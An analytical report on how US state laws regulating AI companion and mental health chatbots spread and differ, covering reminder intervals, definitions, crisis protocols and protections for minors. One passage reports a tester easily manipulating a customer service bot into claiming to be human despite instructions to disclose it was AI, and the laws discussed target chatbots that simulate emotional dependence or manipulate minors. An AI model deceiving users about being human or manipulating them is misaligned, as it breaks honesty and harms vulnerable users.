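| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

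The table matches the New York and California statutes. Mayer Brown and Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* both confirm Washington's intervals, and the Future of Privacy Forum confirms Oregon's. The other seven entries come only from MultiState and may simplify the laws. MultiState's map legend also has a category for states with hourly reminders for minors, but its text doesn't place any state there. Tobey and colleagues note that some of the laws call for "persistent" notices, which an interval doesn't describe.

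A required interval between notices also means little unless the law says when a conversation ends. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that California's law doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so it is unclear whether a short break restarts the interval. Suppose a New Yorker talks to a companion chatbot six times a day for half an hour each time. If every break ends the interaction, the operator must give only one notice a day, even though the user spends three hours with the chatbot.

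### Washington's ban on claiming to be human

An operator can meet all these duties with a timer and a banner, even if the chatbot contradicts the banner. Washington's HB 2225 addresses this by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks whether it is, and from producing any other output that conflicts with the notice.

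An earlier substitute bill, published by the Washington State Legislature, was stricter. It required operators to "prohibit and prevent" such claims, with no mention of reasonable measures, and to give a fresh notice at each new session. The later engrossed text, which incorporates a chamber's amendments and is also published by the legislature, has neither the unqualified wording nor the session notice. A language model can produce a forbidden sentence despite its operator's efforts, and under the earlier wording, one such sentence might have been a violation.

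Californian legislators had already seen why a notice might not be enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) described a customer service bot from the company Bland AI, which a tester used in a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot was instructed to disclose that it was AI but was easy to manipulate into claiming to be human. The committee also mentioned another Californian bill, AB 410, that would require bots to identify themselves at the start and answer truthfully when asked what they are. Washington's ban closely resembled that bill, although nothing shows that Washington's drafters used it.

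Obeying the ban differs from displaying a notice because the operator has to control what the model generates, including in role-play, where users may have asked it to play a human character. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this a shift from disclosure to design. Tobey and colleagues found that by September 2026, Washington was the only state that applied such a requirement to every user, while several others had a similar one only for minors.

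### Why three hours

Neither New York's legislators nor California's seem to have publicly explained the three-hour figure. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that April, sets out the three-hour duty and cites no evidence for it. It lists only Californian bills as related legislation, so it doesn't credit New York. The Assembly committee's July analysis also gives no source for the figure.

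That second analysis also gives a reason to doubt the three-hour interval. It reports that the average Character.AI user spends around two hours a day on the service. If so, an average user could spend all that time in one sitting and never see a reminder. The estimate comes from a website that compiles statistics, and heavy users, who are the main concern, may well spend far longer. Still, the committee had this estimate and didn't compare it with the interval.

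New York's officials explained why they wanted reminders, but not why the reminders should be three hours apart. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025), Assembly member Alex Bores argued that people can know they are talking to AI and still start treating it as human. He said a reminder interrupts the growth of emotional attachment. The governor's office also presented the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. If reminders work by interrupting users, hourly ones should work better than three-hourly ones, unless users learn to ignore them.

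### Whether reminders reduce attachment

Bores's prediction about behaviour is plausible, but the California committees cited no experiment that tested it. The evidence in their analyses is about the problem the reminder is meant to solve. The Assembly committee cited MIT Media Lab research in which about 12% of users had turned to companion chatbots because of loneliness and 14% to discuss personal or mental health issues. In a separate survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, only a small group used it as a companion, and that group reported more loneliness and less social interaction.

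These figures can't show whether a reminder helps, because they don't compare people who receive reminders with people who don't. They also don't show that chatbots cause loneliness, since lonely people may be more likely to seek them out.

A useful experiment would randomly assign users to get no reminder, one every three hours or one every hour, and track their time on the service, their loneliness and their contact with other people. It would have to run for weeks, because attachment builds slowly, and include enough heavy users for the three-hour reminder to appear. It would also need to test the wording, because California's reminder for minors combines a statement that the chatbot is not human with a suggestion to take a break, and any effect might come entirely from the suggestion.

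Such a trial could also show that reminders do harm. A reminder gives no new information to a user who already knows the companion is software, but it might distress someone who has no one else to confide in, particularly during a conversation about suicide. Or it might have no effect because users dismiss it as they do cookie banners. The New York and California statutes require the same reminder whatever its effect.

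A legislature that wanted to learn whether three hours was a good interval between reminders would need evidence beyond California's annual reports. Operators must report how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow, but not how many reminders they displayed, how long sessions lasted, or whether users stopped after seeing a reminder.

### Imitation, convenience and Utah's revision

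The three-hour interval seems to have spread by imitation, since legislators had little or no chance to see how the reminder worked before they adopted it. States could also have taken the number from a shared draft, but a legislature that did so without asking for evidence wouldn't have learned how the reminder works either.

States have a practical reason to copy the three-hour interval. If eleven states chose eleven intervals, operators would have to work out where each user was and run a different timer for each state. A common interval avoids that work, and when nobody knows the best interval, a legislature loses little by choosing the one operators already use. Legislators could therefore reasonably adopt three hours without evidence that it reduces attachment.

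But the laws are less uniform than this defence requires. The states agree on a three-hour interval but not on who should receive the reminder, so operators must treat users differently by state and age. Connecticut and Washington added an hourly interval for minors. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that some operators may respond by showing hourly reminders to everybody, which would make one hour the common standard and leave the three-hour figure with little effect. The defence also does not appear in the California committees' analyses. In those analyses, trade groups objected to reports and audits because of their cost, but to periodic reminders on general-purpose models because they considered them unnecessary. None of the supporters quoted defended the three-hour figure as a shared standard.

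Utah is a better candidate for learning. After the law had been in force for less than eleven months, its original sponsor, Cullimore, identified a group of businesses it shouldn't have covered and narrowed it. Part of the 2024 act was due to expire on 1 May 2025, which gave legislators a reason to revisit it. It is less certain what Cullimore had learned, because Davis Polk's account includes no enforcement case, count of complaints or measured cost. He may have been responding to business lobbying or simply to rereading the text.

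Other states made little use of whatever Utah had learned. Davis Polk thought the narrower duty and the safe harbour would be helpful precedents for them. But less than three months later Maine signed a law that had no safe harbour and applied whether or not a user asked. New York and California didn't make their companion chatbot notices depend on a user asking either. Utah had revised a rule about commerce, to settle which customers needed to be told they were dealing with a chatbot. Legislators who later wrote companion laws in other states were more worried about users who already knew they were talking to one.

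## How companion chatbot laws spread from New York and California

Borrowed wording is easier to recognize in the paragraphs that make up the rest of a companion chatbot law, mainly the product definition, the crisis protocol and the duties toward minors, than in the three-hour reminder, which is a single short clause. Legislators in other states combined passages from New York's and California's 2025 laws, sometimes switched from one to the other mid-session, and added duties that neither state had.

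### Three ways to define a companion

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The word "and" joins the three criteria, so the law doesn't cover a chatbot that never asks about emotions unprompted.

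New York's legislators had also considered a much wider definition. Vanel's March 2025 bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), covered systems that simulate "social human interaction" by remembering users, asking questions, giving advice and talking about personal well-being, as most general assistants with a memory do. Only the enacted text includes the words "designed", "sustained" and "unprompted".

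California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do rather than what its operator intends. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems that adapt to what users write, answer much as a person would and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which includes being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, a tutoring system or coaching assistant could qualify even if companionship is not its main function.

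The third family, the conversational AI service laws of Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, leaves the relationship out of its definition. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) and the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* share the phrase "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", and the wording in the Iowa Legislature's *S.F. 2417*, as introduced, differs only slightly. Tobey and colleagues also include Connecticut in this family.

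Tobey and colleagues group the remaining three states, Georgia, Hawaii and Rhode Island, with those whose laws cover only bots that have human-like features and sustain relationships over time. That description is closer to California's wording than to New York's.

### Washington and Oregon trade definitions

Washington's bill, which Governor Ferguson requested, became public on 31 December 2025. The first version, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2026), took its definition from New York. The two texts' passages on the three behaviours share 50 words in the same order, and Washington's drafters added only three of their own. On the scale that Linder and colleagues used, this passage alone would score about 140, well above 100, the score at which two bills very probably dealt with the same policy.

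By March, Washington had switched to California's definition. The first 17 words of the definition in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) are identical to California's, and it also includes the phrase about sustaining a relationship. The exemptions for video games and voice assistants closely follow California's.

Washington left out only the phrase about social needs. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this phrase makes California's definition slightly wider, but it can be read two ways. If sustaining a relationship is one example of how a chatbot can meet social needs, California covers some systems that Washington doesn't. If meeting social needs is an extra condition, Washington's definition is wider.

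Oregon moved in the opposite direction. A law firm described the state's bill on LexBlog as "reportedly modeled after California's law", which fits the first version well. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), as introduced, covered software "capable of meeting some users' social needs" and included parts of California's general definition of artificial intelligence. The bill applied to any system with at least one of four abilities, including generating output that can influence a person's behaviour, which nearly any chatbot can do.

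The final law, which the Oregon Legislative Assembly passed in early March, includes New York's three behaviours with slightly different wording. *Oregon Senate Bill SB1546* (LegiPlex, 2026) dates the bill's introduction to 2 February, and the Senate passed it on 19 February. The change probably happened between those dates, because *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* (Nieubuurt, 2026) describes the later House amendment as affecting only the crisis protocol.

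The reasons for the two switches are mostly unknown. In Washington, The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* asked legislators to change or remove the test of unprompted questions, and the final law doesn't have it. But the testimony may have had little to do with the change, because legislators didn't adopt the site's other two suggestions, to protect adults as well as minors from manipulative techniques and to restrict chatbots' use of "I" and "me".

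Oregon's legislators at least knew about other states' laws. Nieubuurt, a legislative analyst, told them that California, Illinois, Nevada, New York and Utah had acted on chatbots or AI in behavioural health. He also cited a survey in which one in four young adults had used a chatbot as a friend and one in ten as a romantic partner. His summary does not cover how any of those laws had worked.

The switches show that drafters in both states had access to both definitions. A legislature that only wanted to resemble a leading state could have kept the text it started with. Choosing between the two definitions takes some thought about which products each would cover, but it isn't policy learning, because neither law had yet produced results to compare.

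### One assistant under three definitions

Suppose a company offers a general assistant as a stand-alone app. It drafts emails, explains homework and remembers what users told it last month. Some users talk to it about their marriages, but it never brings up emotional topics itself.

The assistant is probably a companion chatbot under California law because it gives human-like responses and its memory helps it sustain a relationship. California exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but the exemption doesn't cover this assistant because some users confide in it.

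Oregon's law probably doesn't cover the assistant, which remembers users and keeps up personal conversations but doesn't ask the unprompted emotional questions that the definition also requires. The company could also argue that it didn't design the assistant to simulate a relationship. If an update made the assistant open by asking how the user has been feeling since yesterday, the assistant would meet the requirement for unprompted questions, and the company would have to rely on the argument about design.

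Nebraska's law applies to software that "primarily simulates human conversation", regardless of memory or intimacy. A public chat app probably meets that test, although the company might argue that the app's main purpose is producing documents. The same assistant inside an email program would probably be exempt as a feature of other software.

| Version of the assistant | California | Oregon | Nebraska |
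|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone app that never raises emotional topics | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Stand-alone app that asks about feelings unprompted | Probably covered | Arguably covered | Probably covered |
| Feature inside an email program | Covered unless people use it only for exempt purposes | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

An operator could therefore avoid Oregon's law by turning off a feature and Nebraska's by changing where the assistant appears. California's is harder to avoid because it depends on what the system can do. But a wide definition doesn't always bring heavy duties. For adults, Nebraska's law requires a notice if they might be misled and a crisis referral, and it bans programming the service to claim that it is designed to provide professional mental health care. Its other duties toward users protect only minors with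 an account.

### Two published pedigrees

Journalists have traced the 2026 bills to two different sources. NPR reported in September that legislators had largely modelled them on California's SB 243. In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* called bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska "strikingly similar" to Oregon's SB 1546, but with new exemptions. Transformer didn't say that legislators had copied Oregon's bill, but it suspected some coordination among the six states.

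Nebraska's text is a good test of both accounts. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) dates from 21 January. Transformer expected it to die in committee, but the legislature passed its text as half of LB 525; the other half protects farmers' data. The governor signed LB 525 on 14 April. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026), as introduced, is nearly the same as LB 1185.

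Much of the Nebraska text comes from California. Nebraska's rule on misleading a reasonable person shares 16 consecutive words with California's SB 243, while Oregon's version of the rule doesn't use the word "misled". California bars a chatbot from "directly stating" that a minor should engage in sexual conduct, and Nebraska bars "direct statements" to that effect. Oregon's law uses the broader phrase "suggest or state".

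A provision that California dropped is even better evidence. In 2025, analyses for the California State Senate and Assembly described a rule in SB 243 against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does. The final law omits that rule, but Nebraska's and Idaho's bills bar operators from giving minors points or similar rewards "at unpredictable intervals". Whoever wrote that text had probably seen an earlier version of California's bill or something derived from it.

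Other passages appear to come from New York. Nebraska and Idaho use the same 20 consecutive words as Vanel's New York bill to require a referral to crisis services. Vanel's draft is a closer match than New York's enacted law, which names the 9-8-8 crisis line, though anyone adapting the enacted law for another state would also have removed the references to New York. LB 525 also has a customer service exemption that wasn't in LB 1185 and follows New York's almost word for word.

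Nebraska's strongest similarity to Oregon is a list of things a chatbot must not say to minors. The list includes claims to be sentient or human, simulated emotional dependence and role-play of romance between adults and minors. But Nebraska probably didn't take the list from Oregon, because Nebraska's bill had it on 21 January and Oregon's bill, introduced twelve days later, didn't. Oregon's legislators must have added it during the session, either from a bill like Nebraska's or from a draft that both states had received.

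| Passage | Earlier text | Later text | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three relationship behaviours | New York's law | Washington's first draft, Oregon's law | Oregon's first draft |
| Ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" | California's law | Washington's law | Washington's first draft |
| Protocol for "detecting and addressing suicidal ideation" | New York's law | Washington's first draft and law | California's law |
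| Referral to "other appropriate crisis services" | New York's draft and law | Nebraska's and Idaho's bills | California's law |
| Rewards at unpredictable intervals | California's drafts | Nebraska's and Idaho's bills | California's law |
| Simulated emotional dependence | Nebraska's bill | Oregon's law | Oregon's first draft |

NPR's account therefore fits many of the duties in Nebraska's and Idaho's bills, but not their definition, their crisis wording or their list of banned statements. Transformer was right about the resemblance to Oregon, but Oregon can't have been the source of the list. Neither account allows for a bill having more than one source, as most of these bills seem to have had. A ready-made draft from a company could explain why the Nebraska and Idaho bills are nearly identical. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026), a Google representative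 testified for Nebraska's bill at its 9 February hearing, but testimony alone doesn't show who wrote the text.

### The crisis protocol

Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve states require operators to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help. New York's requirement is the earliest. The New York State Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect such talk and for referring the user to a service such as the 9-8-8 line.

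Vanel's bill had also covered users who expressed possible physical or financial harm to others. It required the same referral to crisis services in all these cases, though a referral would do little about a user planning a fraud. The enacted law dropped both kinds of harm to others. Some later laws again covered violence toward others, according to Tobey and colleagues, and several states extended the protocol to severe emotional crises or eating disorders.

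California kept New York's rule that a chatbot may not operate without a protocol, but shifted the protocol's focus to preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must also refer users to help, and operators must publish it and use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thinking. Tobey and colleagues overlook the requirement for evidence-based methods when they say that, outside Oregon, only Hawaii's law refers indirectly to clinical practice. Hawaii's phrase, as they quote it, is the same as California's, so Hawaii probably copied it from California.

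Washington combined the two models. Its legislators replaced New York's definition of a companion with California's, but kept New York's definition of self-harm and its wording on "detecting and addressing" suicidal talk. They also kept a ban on content that encourages self-harm, but softened it to require only reasonable measures from operators. Their first draft had already added eating disorders, so operators now have to distinguish between a teenager who is starving herself and one who wants ordinary advice about food. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that some operators may restrict harmless conversations to be safe.

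Oregon made the largest change. Its first draft required the chatbot to "immediately interrupt" a conversation about suicide, which could have cut off someone who had just begun to ask for help. The final law instead requires "additional intervention" if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral, and operators must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what that intervention should be. Oregon also lets the chatbot refer people under 25 to a youthline, where young people get support from their peers.

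State laws differ on what a chatbot must do when, for example, a 16-year-old tells it she wants to die, receives the number of a crisis line, and keeps writing about death. New York's law requires a protocol for detection and referral but prescribes no further step. Oregon's law requires the chatbot to do something more, but doesn't specify whether a second, more urgent message is enough or a human counsellor has to be involved. Colorado and Georgia also require escalation for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis.

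A failed Virginia bill, SB 796, was more specific. In some high-risk cases, operators would have had to make a reasonable attempt to alert the police or emergency services. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that this raised serious concerns about users' privacy and safety. A false alarm could send police to the home of someone who was writing fiction, and people who feared being reported might stop confiding in the chatbot or in anyone else. Oregon's vaguer wording leaves operators and, eventually, courts to decide whether such notification is required.

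At the other extreme, Nebraska only requires operators to adopt a protocol for making reasonable efforts to give a referral. The law doesn't require them to publish the protocol or report how often they use it, and it sets no clinical standard.

These differences also affect what states can find out later. Operators in California will send annual reports on referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Oregon's first draft gave a similar role to the Oregon Health Authority, which would have set the format of the reports and published a summary, but under the final law operators post the reports on public websites. Washington's operators must also publish their own referral numbers. Anyone comparing operators in Oregon or Washington will have to collect each operator's figures separately, and the operators may not all count referrals the same way.

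### Protecting minors

New York's 2025 law has no special rules for minors. Rhode Island's law has none either and, like New York's, requires notices every three hours for all users, so New York may have been its main model. The other ten states added protections for children and teenagers, and these protections vary much more from state to state than the crisis protocols do.

California's rules for minors are the narrowest. Besides giving notices and reminders to take a break, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from showing a known minor sexually explicit images or directly stating that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. An operator could let its chatbot flirt with a 14-year-old for months, or tell her it would be heartbroken if she left, without breaking that rule.

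Oregon's law covers both cases by extending the sexual-content rule to suggestions and requiring operators to take reasonable measures against simulated romantic interest and simulated "emotional dependence on the user". The quoted phrase refers to the chatbot pretending to depend on the child, not to the child depending on the chatbot. The rule clearly covers a chatbot telling a child that it would be lonely without her, but it may not cover a chatbot telling her that she doesn't need her friends because she has it.

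The sentence has another weakness, which Nebraska's version shares. Both states list statements of emotional dependence among those that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are talking to a human. An operator could argue that the rule doesn't cover a chatbot that says "I'm only a program, but I need you," because it isn't misleading anyone. A court might reject this argument because the law names emotional dependence, but clearer drafting would have avoided the question.

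Washington approached dependence from the child's side. Its law requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The first draft listed three:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise meant to foster attachment or prolong use
- simulated distress, loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave

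Legislators then added five more: imitating a romantic partnership, promoting isolation from family or friends, encouraging secrecy toward parents, discouraging breaks, and soliciting gifts or purchases to keep up the relationship. They also extended the duties to chatbots "directed to minors", so operators of those chatbots can't avoid the duties by not asking users' ages.

The Future of Privacy Forum considers many of these terms hard to apply. The law doesn't define "excessive praise", and a reminder to continue yesterday's conversation might count as prompting a child to return. The law also bars chatbots from encouraging minors to withhold information from "parents or other trusted adults", but a chatbot could protect a child with abusive parents by advising her not to tell them she has called a helpline.

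Oregon's law also has the rule on leaving, in similar words and with the same three triggers: ending a conversation, cutting back on use and deleting an account. California's and New York's 2025 laws have no similar rule. Washington's bill was public about a month before Oregon's was formally introduced, so Oregon's drafters could have adapted it, although both bills may have relied on another text. Either way, states were by then borrowing passages that neither California nor New York had enacted.

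California's law gives minors special protections only if the operator knows they are minors, and it gives operators no reason to find out. Georgia and Colorado addressed this gap by requiring "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating users' ages, though Georgia requires them only where proportionate to the risk that users could reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. Gluck and Fryc also list hourly notices for minors in Georgia and Hawaii, a detail missing from MultiState's June comparison.

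Age estimation intrudes on privacy because an operator has to collect or infer information about every user, including adults, to identify the minors. Georgia seems to accept this intrusion only where the danger is greatest, but its limit leaves out dangers that have nothing to do with sex. A chatbot that can't produce explicit content may still encourage a lonely 13-year-old to rely on it, and Georgia might not require the operator to estimate her age.

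Connecticut departed furthest from the other states. Most of the laws require operators to take reasonable measures against particular outputs, but Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion chatbot at all if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues describe Connecticut's list of harms as broader than those in other states, and it includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

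An operator in Washington whose filters usually work has a defence when one bad message gets through. In Connecticut, the operator has to judge before launch what the chatbot could do. A language model can generate almost any text, so the effect of Connecticut's rule will depend heavily on how courts interpret "reasonably foreseeable". If they read it broadly, some companies may find it easier to exclude minors than to prove that a general-purpose model is incapable of the listed harms.

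### Common structure, different duties

The laws have become similar in outline, but their duties differ enough that Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies not to assume that complying with California's law satisfies Washington's and Oregon's.

Some of the differences are reinvention, meaning changes a later adopter makes to a policy it takes over. Oregon's additional intervention is a clear case because legislators started with a crisis protocol much like California's and changed what happens after the referral. The age estimation in Georgia and Colorado also fits because it repairs a weakness in duties other states had already adopted. Washington's list of manipulative techniques extends California's protections for minors into an area they didn't cover. Connecticut's ban is closer to a new policy because it regulates whether companies can offer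 a product, rather than how the product behaves.

By contrast, the Nebraska and Idaho bills share a definition, a crisis rule and a list of banned statements, and differ mainly in exemptions and small points of drafting. Idaho's bill as introduced, for example, covered suicidal thoughts but not self-harm. These differences don't suggest that either state had thought differently about how to protect users.

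None of the reinventions depended on results from New York or California. A legislator can see from the text alone that California's law doesn't require operators to look for minors, or that a referral doesn't help someone who ignores it. The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths could therefore have been a common shock that led several states to strengthen the same parts of the law. But they couldn't explain why Nebraska's and Oregon's laws share a list, or why Washington's and Oregon's share three triggers.

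New York started without any protections for minors but added them in October. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* put them in a new article of the state's business law, directly after the article containing its 2025 companion law.

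## How mental health chatbot laws spread

Most companion chatbot laws let companies sell the product but regulate how it behaves. For chatbots that offer therapy, legislators first had to decide whether companies could sell them at all. In 2025, Utah allowed them with conditions, while Nevada and Illinois banned them. Of the six states that followed in 2026, four borrowed from Illinois and none adopted Utah's design, although a Utah agency had spent months studying the products before the bill.

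### Three designs from 2025

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), known as HB 452, covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist. It applies only if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. It doesn't cover apps that only play scripted exercises. A covered chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after a week's absence and whenever a user asks. The supplier can't sell what users type or use it to choose which products to advertise to them. Fines reach $2,500 per violation.

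HB 452 also gives suppliers a defence if the state accuses them of practising without a licence. To qualify, a supplier must file a written safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development and how the supplier tests that the chatbot poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed human. Pluribus News' *Legislators move to rein in AI therapy* described this as a safe harbour from state enforcement, but the defence doesn't protect a supplier that breaks HB 452's own rules on disclosure, data and advertising. Filing a policy is optional, so Aldhalimi (2026), in *Governing AI for Mental Health*, considers the clinical safeguards essentially voluntary.

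The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids AI providers from stating or implying that their systems can provide professional mental health care, or from calling them therapists or counsellors. It also forbids offering a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional care if a person provided it, so a company can't comply just by deleting the word "therapist" from its advertising. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and managing notes, and public schools can't use it to do a counsellor's mental health work. AI providers risk a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation.

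Illinois regulated therapy services through its General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, or HB 1806. Under the act, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for administrative tasks and for "supplementary support", such as keeping records. They can't let it conduct therapeutic conversations or detect clients' emotions, and they must approve any treatment plan it drafts. Aldhalimi classes this as a law about clinicians and Utah's as a law about technology, but the Illinois ban on offering therapy also applies to companies.

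None of the three laws clearly covers a general assistant that people happen to confide in. Nevada's ban on offering care depends on what the system was programmed for, Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and Utah's definition depends on what the supplier claims or users reasonably believe. A company that sells a general assistant and never mentions therapy can probably stay outside all three.

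The dates make copying among the three states unlikely. Representative Bob Morgan introduced Illinois's bill on 28 January 2025 (Illinois General Assembly, *HB1806*, 2025). Utah's bill followed on 10 February (ETO AGORA, *Utah HB 452*, 2025), and Nevada's on 11 March (BillTrack50, 2025), two weeks before Utah's became law. Legislators shared a concern but wrote quite different laws about it, as we would expect if they were responding to a common shock.

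### Utah's study before the bill

Utah opened its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in July 2024 and made mental health chatbots its first subject. The State of Utah's *Generative AI in Mental Health* (2024), a presentation by the office's director, Zach Boyd, describes the work up to October. Staff spoke with hundreds of people, including clinicians, insurers and academics, reviewed the scientific literature and held a public input session. They found that some AI tools were safe and effective and others were not, and concluded that the state should require evidence comparable to what it would expect of other devices.

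The office considered a ban but rejected it because stifling innovation "may itself harm consumers". It also saw "numerous obstacles" to licensing chatbots directly. It proposed a safe harbour for companies that met standards such as keeping human oversight until a product had proved safe, monitoring bad outcomes and having a third party audit them.

The law that followed, HB 452, was weaker on safety than the office's proposals. It doesn't require human oversight, lets suppliers audit themselves, and mentions efficacy reviews only as part of the optional policy. The office had listed putting users' wellbeing before engagement among protections for all consumers, but legislators moved that into the optional policy too. Companies also got less legal protection than the office had suggested, since the safe harbour it proposed would have covered certain negligence claims.

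Utah arranged a supervised trial, but too late to inform the bill much. Pluribus reported that the office agreed with a Utah company in December to test a mental health chatbot with teenagers in school. Legislators introduced HB 452 about two months later. The office's stated default was to observe and take no action, and to propose legislation only once it understood a problem well, but it seems to have expected a bill from the start. In the month the office opened, Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare* reported that a draft would probably circulate by the end of the year. The office's study therefore probably affected the bill's contents more than whether there would be a bill.

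Utah did this research before legislating, and few of the chatbot laws followed similar research. It wasn't policy learning in the strict sense, because no state yet had a policy on therapy chatbots whose effects Utah could examine. But other states could learn from Utah's work. Boyd and Nina de Lacy, a physician at the University of Utah, published its lessons in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, according to the university's SCI Institute.

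### What later states took

The table lists the six states that followed in 2026. Its dates come from Becker's Behavioral Health and, for Delaware, BillSponsor's *Delaware House Bill 191* (2026).

| State | Enacted | Main rule for companies | Closest 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 1 April | No AI that claims to be a qualified mental health professional | Nevada, in part |
| Maine | 13 April | No therapy without a licensed professional | Illinois |
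| Delaware | 23 April | No medical or nursing titles for AI | None |
| Colorado | 3 June | No claim that AI provides psychotherapy | Illinois for therapists, Nevada for companies |
| Vermont | 17 June | No mental health services without a professional, except in approved studies | Illinois |
| Rhode Island | 22 June | No therapy without a licensed professional | Illinois |

The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as introduced in January, clearly borrows from Illinois. Its list of supplementary tasks matches Illinois's for 36 words in a row, which alone would score 108 on the scale Linder and colleagues used, just above the 100-point mark. But the bill omits Illinois's ban on detecting emotions, and it requires therapists who record sessions to tell clients how the AI tool will store the data and whether it will use the data for training.

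Illinois defines administrative support as tasks that "do not involve communication" and then gives drafting communications as an example. Maine's bill has "therapeutic communication" instead, which removes the contradiction, and so does Colorado's law. The drafters in both states either read the text closely or worked from a version of the Illinois bill without the error.

Colorado's legislators started with Illinois's rule for companies but dropped it. *House Bill 26-1195* keeps much of Illinois's vocabulary and many of its limits on therapists. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, the bill as introduced also barred any company from offering psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it. The final law only bars companies from implying that an AI system provides psychotherapy, is equivalent to a licensed therapist, or keeps data as confidential as a therapist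 would. A company that avoids those claims isn't breaking the new rule, though Colorado's older licensing laws might still apply. Becker's therefore overstates the law when it says the law "prohibits AI therapy chatbots".

Vermont's ban, as quoted by Digital Health Insights (2026), closely follows the wording of Illinois's but replaces therapy with "mental health services" and exempts approved research. Vermont's rules for professionals are looser. Professionals may use AI tools that meet federal health privacy rules as long as they stay within their scope of practice and review and approve the services, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Rhode Island combined two families of law. It has Illinois's ban and a consent rule for recorded sessions, and the Rhode Island General Assembly describes the consent rule as applying to "AI companion models", a term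 from New York's companion law. Becker's reports that Rhode Island's law takes effect in January 2027, while Manatt reports that it has been in force since June.

Tennessee's law resembles Nevada's ban on false claims. Nevada also bans offering the service, but Becker's mentions no such ban in Tennessee. AI Law Wiki's *Maine LD 2082 AI Mental Health Ban 2026* (2026) notes that Tennessee also lets injured people sue under its consumer protection act, which none of the three 2025 laws does. Delaware's act bars nonhuman entities from being licensed as nurses or physicians or using those titles. It is probably the Delaware law that Tobey and colleagues counted among the mental health chatbot laws, but BillSponsor's summary doesn't mention therapy. Without Delaware, the total falls from nine states to eight.

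The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2026) was the closest thing to a copy of Utah's law. Like HB 452, it dealt with disclosure, personal information and advertising by mental health chatbots. It had one sponsor, a Republican, and LegiScan's *LA SB5* (2026) records that it died after going to committee.

More bans may follow. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reported that Missouri's legislature had sent the governor SB 1019, which included a ban on AI therapy chatbots. Missouri is missing from the September list by Tobey and colleagues, which suggests but doesn't prove that the bill failed. A New York bill modeled on Illinois's law, still pending when Aldhalimi wrote, would allow penalties of up to $50,000 per violation.

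### Why licensing rules are easy to adopt

Every state already licenses therapists, so a legislature that adopts the Illinois design can use its existing definitions, boards and penalties. Much of the drafting is replacing Illinois's list of licences with the state's own. In *Testimony of Representative Amy D. Kuhn introducing LD 2082*, Kuhn (2026) recommended Maine's bill partly because it avoided "an entirely new and disconnected system".

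It also costs the state little. In a fiscal note, the Maine Legislature expected the licensing department to absorb any extra costs, and Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) projected minimal work for the state. These low estimates suggest that officials expected few investigations. Utah's design is more demanding because it requires an agency to receive safety policies and people who can judge whether a company's testing was adequate.

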